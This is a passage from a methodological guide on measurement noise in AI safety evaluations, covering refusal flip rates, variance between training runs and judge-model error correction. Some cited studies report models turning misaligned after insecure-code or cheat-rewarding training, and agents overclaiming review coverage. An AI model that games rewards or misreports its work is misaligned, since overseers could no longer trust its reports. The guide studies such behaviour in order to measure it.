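Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the questions' average scores in Miller's test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean score is 2/3 at a temperature of 1 and rises to 3/4 at zero, where each average is rounded to 0 or 1. The same rounding would be dangerous in a safety test. If a model complies 20% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest, its harm rate is 10%. But if one token decided between refusal and compliance, the harm rate at temperature zero would be 0%.

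Real answers contain many tokens, so the most likely first word doesn't always lead to the most common verdict, and the bias can be in either direction. In the refusal study described next, compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature users will get and reduce noise by averaging.

### How often refusals change

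*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same harmful request vary. The study used 876 prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five sampling seeds each, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

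Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label. This share, the flip rate, overstates the instability because one odd label among 20 counts as a flip. By a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, 7 to 12% of prompts were unstable. The flip rate also depends on the rubric. When Larsen used only two labels, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with it counted as refusal.

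The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few areas. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable by the stricter measure, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the prompts into these categories by keyword, so the boundaries are rough. Still, an evaluator with a limited budget could reasonably collect more answers in the categories where a first round shows disagreement.

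The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Comparing the texts showed that much of the variation at temperature zero comes from the models. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences to floating-point arithmetic in batched processing.

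The judge also added noise because Larsen had left its temperature at the default of 1. Among prompts with five identical answers, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, it would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. Llama's verdicts changed on only 0.2% of prompts with identical answers but on about 19% of prompts where the answers differed, which suggests that its flips came from the answers rather than the judge. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models, so the 7.8% combines generation variance and grader noise in unknown proportions.

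Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures. The evidence is how often the majority label of a small sample matched the majority label of all the answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Answers per prompt | Four temperatures pooled (out of 20) | Temperature 0 (out of 5) | Temperature 1 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
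| 5 | 96.3% | 100%* | 100%* |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – |

*By construction, since the sample contains all the answers.

These percentages overstate the reliability of small samples, because each sample is part of the set used to check it. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and complies otherwise. The majority of three answers would match the majority of five 81% of the time if the five include those three, but only 50% of the time if all five are new.

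A majority label is also a poor summary of risk. If a model complies with a request one time in five, three sampled answers will include at least two refusals 90% of the time and be all refusals 51% of the time. Three answers are therefore often enough to identify the model's usual response to a prompt, but too few to establish that it never complies. However, one answer per prompt may be enough to estimate an average harm rate over many prompts.

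### Generation noise when comparing two models

Repeated answers to each prompt help more when comparing two models than when evaluating one. Using the same prompts for both models cancels much of the variance between prompts, but their generation variances add because the models' random choices are independent.

Wang measured generation noise and prompt noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that generation noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from generation. The ratio was about one sixth when Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

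Averaging can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for statistical significance, given one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 when combined with averaging over many answers per question.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not adjust for clusters of related questions. Generation noise may be less dominant in safety tests. Wang attributes the finding to similar training data, which makes the same questions difficult for different models. But two developers may have different refusal policies, in which case the prompt component would cancel less. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict on a prompt also has little generation variance to average away. Someone could check this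 for refusals using Larsen's published answers.

Evaluators sometimes make the opposite mistake and report only the variation between repeated runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for testing AI agents, for calculating its confidence intervals this way. Such intervals suit only claims about those tasks.

When an evaluator wants to estimate generation variance, computing the variance for each prompt and then averaging gives a much more precise estimate than the spread of a few overall scores from the same data. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

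The average of K answers to a prompt still contains generation noise, so to estimate the prompt component, the evaluator must subtract E[σ²]/K from the variance between the prompts' observed averages. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of the component on MATH500 had errors of about 70% from five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Harm per response and harm over several tries

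How many answers to collect depends on the estimand, and repeated answers make several possible. If p_i is the probability that the model answers prompt i harmfully, then

- harm per response is the average of p_i,
- the share of prompts with any harmful response in K tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K, and
- consistent safety over K tries is the average of (1 − p_i)^K.

The last two measures add up to 100% if they use the same prompts and the same K, so either can be calculated from the other. This no longer holds when the evaluator applies consistent safety to groups of prompts, so that a group passes only if every answer to every prompt in it is safe.

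The two hypothetical models with a harm rate of 10% show how far these quantities can diverge:

| Model | Harm per response | Any harm in 5 tries | Safe in all 5 tries | Any harm in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies 20% of the time with half of the prompts | 10% | 34% | 66% | 49% |
| Always complies with one prompt in ten | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Harm per response is the natural measure for ordinary traffic, where most people ask once. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, so the share of prompts with at least one harmful response is more relevant for them. In Larsen's data, about 6% of all answers were fully compliant, but 13% of prompt-model pairs had at least one compliant answer among 20. For those pairs, the median expected number of attempts until the first compliant answer was two. Any such share needs to be reported with the number of attempts, K, because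 it can only rise with more attempts.

Published results have sometimes left it unclear whether the unit is the prompt or the response. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. On 328 held-out prompts, the model produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. This is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not state how many of these were harmful.

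Kaur points out that the per-response rate matters more for a claim about deployment because users receive responses, and that the model card doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have had from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. Kaur recommends that developers state the number of responses per prompt and count events and trials in the same unit.

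Capability researchers have recently begun to measure consistency on a large scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counts a family as passed only if the model gives 16 correct answers, four for each variant (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that measure, the same five models passed an average of 85.8% of families.

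The gap reflects differences between the variants as well as generation variance. It doesn't show how reliable models are on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected questions that models sometimes get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

The results do show why an evaluator can't derive consistency from a single-try score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few families. A safety evaluator who assumed independence could overestimate how many prompts will eventually produce a harmful answer.

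## Different results from repeated training runs

Training the same model again, with the same data and settings, would probably produce a somewhat different harm rate. Results reported "over several seeds" don't always measure this variation, because "seed" has two meanings. A training seed sets the random choices during training, while a sampling seed determines which of its possible answers a finished model gives. Larsen's refusal study varied sampling seeds.

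### What changes between runs

Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning continues from existing weights on a smaller dataset, but the popular LoRA method adds new weights, some of which start at random values. In both stages, the random seed sets these starting values and usually the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates answers during training and learns from their scores, so a high-scoring answer it happens to generate early on can change what it learns later.

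Training again with the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model two more times from its original seed and starting weights. They gave every copy the same safety training and compared how often the models failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful prompts. These rates correlated at 0.84 between runs with the same seed, barely higher than the 0.81 between runs with different seeds. When two models shared one pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training, the correlation was 0.985. Small numerical differences between computations can evidently change the outcome of a long training run, so which pretraining run a model comes from matters more than which seed was used.

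Repeated answers from one trained model can't reveal this variation. The harm rate measured on run r is

h_r = μ + u_r + e_r,

where μ is the recipe's average harm rate, u_r is the distance between this run's true rate and that average, and e_r is the error from using a limited number of prompts and answers. More answers shrink e_r, but u_r is the same in all of them. An evaluator with one run therefore can't tell how large u_r tends to be.

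In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an influential early language model, 25 times so that other researchers could draw conclusions about the procedure.

### Repeated runs on capability tests

In an early measurement on larger models, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. They changed only the seed for the initial weights, keeping the data order fixed. They saved each model at 21 points during training and tested it on 13 benchmarks.

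The team concluded that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval from the test questions. But this compares a standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the margin by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
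| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On this scale, the variation between runs was larger than the error from the questions on five of the 14 tests (MMLU appears in two formats). All five have thousands of questions, which makes that error small. However, some of the scores were very low, and on the standard MMLU format the models' scores were still at chance level.

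Training is sometimes stable apart from an occasional bad run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. A random sample of three of those ten runs would miss both outliers 47% of the time.

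In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The standard error from the choice of questions was only 1.7 points, which gives the usual margin of 3.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the gap between these seeds. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. All three models still wrote their reasoning in Greek, so how much results vary between seeds can depend on which outcome is measured.

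### Repeated runs on safety tests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much this effect varies between runs in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They ran each combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Further runs on answers that Llama had written itself brought the total to 150 saved models. Each answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model identified the answers that fulfilled the request.

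Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. At a temperature of 0.7, generation variance adds to the spread between runs. Fraser and colleagues attribute all the variation at temperature zero to the training seed, although batched processing might have caused some of it. Llama was more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

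Results on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, also vary between repeated runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. They scored the answers to 240 prompts for alignment from 0 to 10. The models trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than those trained on secure code on both seeds for two of the 12 models, on only one seed for three, and on neither for seven.

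For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the two versions was 0.99 points on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and only the larger gap was significant. A study with one seed would therefore have reported a significant gap or a nonsignificant one, depending on the seed. This doesn't prove that the two runs differ, since estimates of the same effect can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

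Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the reinforcement learning itself. They trained a model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Such training tends to make a model misbehave elsewhere too, and they tested whether first training it on documents describing such cheating as acceptable would prevent this wider misalignment. The documents increased it instead. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

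There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the observed division gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Nine runs divided this way can't produce a smaller p-value, however many questions each model answers. The error bars in the paper's main chart are calculated by pooling evaluation samples from all the runs in a group. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this can underestimate the variation between runs, and they give intervals across runs in an appendix.

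Other safety studies have found smaller differences. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the standard deviation of the attack success rate across three seeds was between 0.5 and 2.5 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes at up to 12 stages of training. The rate of unsafe answers never differed by more than 2.3 points, but the rate at which models refused harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. But a study with only two or three runs can easily miss an occasional failure, so these figures don't establish that the recipes are stable.

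### An interval over runs and an interval over prompts

Suppose a developer uses a new safety method to train a model three times and tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 independent prompts. The harm rates are 8%, 10% and 12%. If each run counts as one observation, the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the standard error is 2/√3 = 1.15 points. The t distribution multiplier for three observations is 4.30, which gives a 95% interval of 5.0% to 15.0%.

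The developer might instead pool the 3,000 answers and use the textbook formula:

SE = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,000) = 0.0055.

The pooled interval is 8.9% to 11.1%. If the old method has a known harm rate of 12%, the new method looks clearly better under the pooled interval, but the interval over runs does not establish that it is better.

With R runs and n prompts per run, the variance of the average harm rate is approximately

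Var(h̄) = σ²_run / R + p(1 − p) / (Rn).

Adding prompts reduces only the second term, the variance due to the limited number of prompts. In the example, the observed variance between runs is 4 squared percentage points, of which about 0.9 comes from the limited number of prompts and about 3.1 from training. Even with unlimited prompts, the interval over runs would narrow only from ±5.0 to about ±4.4 points, whereas the pooled interval would shrink to zero. Spreading the same 3,000 answers over ten runs would narrow the interval over runs to about ±1.8 points.

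*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the developer's mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. It recommends reducing each run to one number before computing any statistics, and using at least ten seeds. The pooled interval can still be used for a narrower question. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that resampling prompts can describe the uncertainty about existing models, but can't replace inference across training seeds.

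Most studies test every run on the same prompts, so the spread between runs leaves out much of the prompt-sampling variance. Wang makes this criticism of Madaan and colleagues' design.

The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, accounts for variance from both training runs and test items by resampling both. If researchers apply two methods to the same pretrained models, it keeps each model's pair of results together. With only three runs, though, its confidence intervals will usually be too narrow, as with any bootstrap on very few clusters.

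Three training runs can be enough to detect a large effect. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a safety training method on three seeds and reported that a measure of sensitivity to prompt templates fell from 23.80 ± 2.36 to 11.92 ± 1.04. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the 95% interval over runs for the reduction is roughly 7 to 17 points.

### When other runs matter

A claim about one released model doesn't need to account for variance between training runs, because all the model's users will receive answers from the same weights. The evaluation can therefore treat the training run as a fixed factor.

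A claim that a training method reduces harm must account for variation between training runs, because other developers will use the method in new runs. So must a claim about a retrained model that relies on the old version's test results. Some claims need to account for variation in only some stages of training. For example, an evaluator who claims that a released model stays safe when customers fine-tune it can treat pretraining as fixed but must include variation between fine-tuning runs.

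### Substitutes for repeating large runs

An obvious objection to repeated training runs is that nobody can afford to train a frontier model ten times. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) described the ideal comparison of two training methods, with repeated runs over every source of variation, as prohibitively expensive. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for each of ten 7-billion-parameter runs, and frontier models are far larger. Even in small studies, researchers must choose between repeated runs and other uses of the budget. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

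The cheapest substitute for repeating a large training run is to repeat the training on small models. This can expose an unreliable method early, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment on both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so repeated runs of a small model could easily have missed it. Both outliers in *PolyPythias* were also models of the largest size tested.

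Repeating only the final stages of training is often affordable. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly once. Repeating these stages is the right experiment for a claim about applying a safety method to one particular pretrained model, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining that matters for a claim about the whole training recipe.

Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained each model twice, separately and with different seeds, to produce 150 models. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average rate of non-refusal, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. With the data fixed, the safety-training seed accounts for only 19/51, or 37%, of the remaining variance.

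The estimated average for a pretraining dataset had a standard error of 3.44 points with a single model and 1.99 with three pretraining runs, each followed by one round of safety training. Based on the same variance shares, three rounds of safety training on one pretrained model would only reduce the error to about 3.0. The shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for pretraining runs is 16 to 59%), and the models had at most a billion parameters, so evaluators can't apply the 37% as a correction to frontier models.

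*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of one model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After initial fine-tuning, their scores on refusal, instruction following and capability were within about a point of one another, but identical further training led to very different results. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two pretrained models that look alike before safety training will respond to it in the same way.

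Another substitute is to test several checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Across capability benchmarks, the variation among a run's last checkpoints correlated closely with the variation from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Checkpoints can help identify noisy benchmarks, but a high correlation doesn't mean that results vary as much between checkpoints as between runs.

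No one has shown that the relationship holds for harm rates either, and one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs gives reason to doubt it. Misalignment in that run stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply, so differences between its checkpoints reflect the course of training rather than random variation between runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run and clusters its standard errors accordingly.

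Averaging over checkpoints is still useful for comparing two existing models. In Wang's comparison of two runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5. This is strong evidence that one run produced better checkpoints than the other, but it doesn't show that the same training recipe would produce better checkpoints if both runs were repeated.

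If none of these substitutes is good enough, researchers can limit the claim to the models they trained. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of models and fine-tuning datasets with one seed each, because extra seeds would have required much more computing time. It states that its intervals cover variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs.

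## Errors and inconsistency of a single grader

The harm rates in the previous sections all depend on a grader's verdicts. Averaging reduces noise in those verdicts but not systematic errors. Evaluators can find these errors only by checking the verdicts against labels they trust more, usually from people.

### How often judge models change their verdicts

A judge model's verdict can vary for the same reasons as any other generated text. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software never set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, as also happened in Larsen's refusal study. Some answers near the pass/fail line received a different verdict in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

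Setting the temperature to zero reduced these flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers under five sampling configurations. Even when the settings enforced greedy decoding, one or two of the seven borderline items still flipped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges can't reduce flips this way. The reduction also varies by judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

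Two larger studies measured how often two identical runs of a judge disagreed at temperature zero. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether the actions in records of AI agents were safe. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better, using two benchmarks of general requests.

| Judge | Task | Disagreement between identical runs |
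|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Quality | 0.1–0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Safety | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Safety | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quality | 4.9–5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safety | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Safety | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Safety | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Quality | 5.2–9.7% |

The rates vary so much that one judge's published figure is a poor guide to another's. The safety figures may also be too high for routine grading, because half of the records that Weng and colleagues drew from one of their two benchmarks were ambiguous cases, which make up only about a tenth of that benchmark.

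A judge without a temperature setting can still be fairly consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether agents with incomplete reviews had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or claimed full coverage. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. Choosing one of the eight verdicts at random for each case moved the main results by less than one percentage point.

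### What averaging does to noise

Suppose a grader flags answer i as harmful with probability g_i. The variance of the labels is then

Var(label) = Var(g) + E[g(1 − g)].

The first term comes from differences between the answers, and the second is grader noise. Two verdicts on the same answer disagree with probability 2g(1 − g), so the noise variance is half the average disagreement rate. An evaluator can estimate that rate by having the grader grade a sample of answers twice.

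In the hypothetical evaluation with 2,000 answers and a harm rate of 4%, the variance of the labels is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If 2% of verdicts differed between two runs, grader noise would account for 0.01 of that variance. The naive standard error of 0.44 percentage points already includes this noise, because it is calculated from the total variance of the labels. Grading every answer many times would remove nearly all the noise but only lower the standard error to about √(0.0284 / 2,000), or 0.38 points. With a fixed number of judge calls, grading new answers therefore reduces the standard error more than regrading old ones.

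Ayyagari's results show the same pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12.5% of the comparisons on one benchmark changed at least once in ten runs, but no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed. Six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ten-model ranking could not be separated statistically. A perfectly consistent judge would also have left six pairs unresolved, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise added one unresolved pair in total.

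Noise still matters when there is little to average over, as when a release decision depends on a few borderline items. It can also reorder models that are nearly tied. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the set of top three models on one benchmark differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Noise averages out only if it is independent from one answer to the next. If a provider replaces the judge with a new version halfway through a test, many verdicts may shift together. In Ayyagari's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models.

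Averaging a grader's repeated verdicts brings the score closer to the grader's long-run average, which may be wrong. Suppose a judge flags a certain harmless answer 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote makes its verdict on that answer more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. The probability of error rises from 60% for one verdict to 75% for a majority vote of 11 and about 98% for a majority vote of 101.

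Even purely random mistakes do not cancel out when harmful answers are rare. If the true harm rate is 4% and a judge mislabels a random 2% of all answers, the harmful answers it misses will make up 0.08% of the total, and the harmless answers it wrongly flags will make up 1.92%. The measured harm rate will be about 5.8%, no matter how many answers the evaluator collects.

### Correcting the harm rate for grader error

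Two numbers describe a grader's errors if the labels are simply "harmful" and "harmless". Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly harmless answers that it passes. If h is the true harm rate, flagged answers consist of the harmful ones that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The observed rate p is therefore

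p = h × Se + (1 − h)(1 − Sp) = h(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for h gives the corrected harm rate:

h = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for judge models. The estimator assumes that the grader does better than chance (Se + Sp > 1).

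Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of answers. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 3.75%. Of 2,000 answers, 75 would be harmful, and the judge would catch about 64 of them. It would also flag about 96 of the 1,925 harmless answers, so three in five of its 160 flags would be false alarms.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. It would be 1.3% if specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, and 6.1% if specificity were 0.97. Much larger changes in sensitivity have less effect here. A sensitivity of 0.75 gives 4.3%, and 0.95 gives 3.3%. Specificity matters more because, when most answers are harmless, even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

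The correction can also give an impossible result. With the same judge, an observed rate of 4% becomes −1.25%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of answers even if none were harmful. The shortfall might be due to chance, or the assumed specificity might be too low for these answers. An evaluator would report an estimate of zero, but this would be evidence that the model is harmless only if the interval was also narrow.

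### Uncertainty in the human-labelled answers

Evaluators rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity and have to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry the uncertainty in these estimates into the interval. With n test answers, m₁ harmful calibration answers and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

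Var(h) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + h² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of test answers, the second from the estimate of specificity, and the third from the estimate of sensitivity. Dividing by (Se + Sp − 1)² magnifies all three, and this effect grows rapidly as the judge's performance approaches chance.

If the evaluator in the 8% example has 2,000 independent test answers and a calibration set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. Treating sensitivity and specificity as known would give only 0.76 points. About 92% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so collecting more test answers would barely reduce the standard error. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0 to 8.3%.

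They also propose a rule for dividing a limited number of human labels between the two kinds of answer. Here, the rule would assign about 174 of the 200 labels to harmless answers, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. In their simulations, with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

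An alternative is to estimate the harm rate from human labels alone. If people label 200 randomly chosen answers and the true harm rate is 3.75%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, about half that of the corrected estimate from 2,000 judge verdicts. Lee and colleagues compare the precision of the two approaches, given the same number of human labels and an unlimited number of verdicts. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They tested seven judges on one benchmark of human preferences, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone.

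Many safety evaluations report rates below 6%, so a judge that is right 95% of the time may add little to a random sample of human labels. A judge with very few false alarms can still be worth using. Evaluators can also combine human labels with the judge's verdicts using PPI++, which Fiedler (2026) describes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. PPI++ starts from the average human label and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, weighted to reduce the variance. The weight can fall to zero if the judge is useless.

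### What must stay the same between calibration and test

The corrected rate assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration answers as on the test answers. The share of harmful answers can differ between the two sets, so evaluators may include a much larger share in the calibration set than they expect in the test.

Some other corrections lack this flexibility. Prediction-powered inference, on which PPI++ is based, adds the average gap between human and judge labels in the calibration set to the observed rate. Suppose half of the calibration answers are harmful. The judge from the earlier example would flag 45% of them, so the method would add 5 points to the observed 8% and report 13% instead of 3.75%. It would be correct on average if the calibration set were a random sample of the test answers. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, only the Rogan–Gladen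 correction stayed unbiased when the share of positive labels differed between the two sets but the judge's behaviour did not.

A judge may behave differently when the answers differ in length, style or subject. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, so the right verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version won more often than it lost, by a margin of 97% of all pairs. Command R favoured the version without the apology by a margin of 49%. The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, but adding an apology to one model's answers still shifted its win rate by up to 15 points.

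These judges are older, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But a judge with this bias would miss more harm from a model that apologises before complying than from one that complies immediately. Calibrating the judge on the second model's answers would overstate its sensitivity to harm in the first model's answers. Running the judge repeatedly on the same answers would not reveal the bias, because it could make the same error each time.

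Fiedler found that a judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. The study measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same calibration for both models led to the wrong one being rated better with high confidence.

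The algebra explains why. With the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, the difference between the corrected rates is

h_A − h_B = (p_A − p_B) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Applying the same correction to both models only enlarges the observed difference and can never change which model looks safer. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 4% and the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 on model A's answers and 0.97 on model B's. The judge will flag 8.2% of A's answers and 6.3% of B's. Correcting both rates using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A's answers increases this false difference from 1.9 points to 2.4 points.

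A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each model's own test answers. This costs more and produces few harmful examples. At a harm rate of 3.75%, people would need to label nearly 2,700 random answers to find 100 harmful ones. Evaluators who can't afford this should at least check whether the judge's errors differ between models before sharing a calibration set. Fiedler recommends reporting judge quality for each model with an interval, but warns that even if the interval for the difference in quality between models includes zero, this doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

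### False alarms when harm is rare

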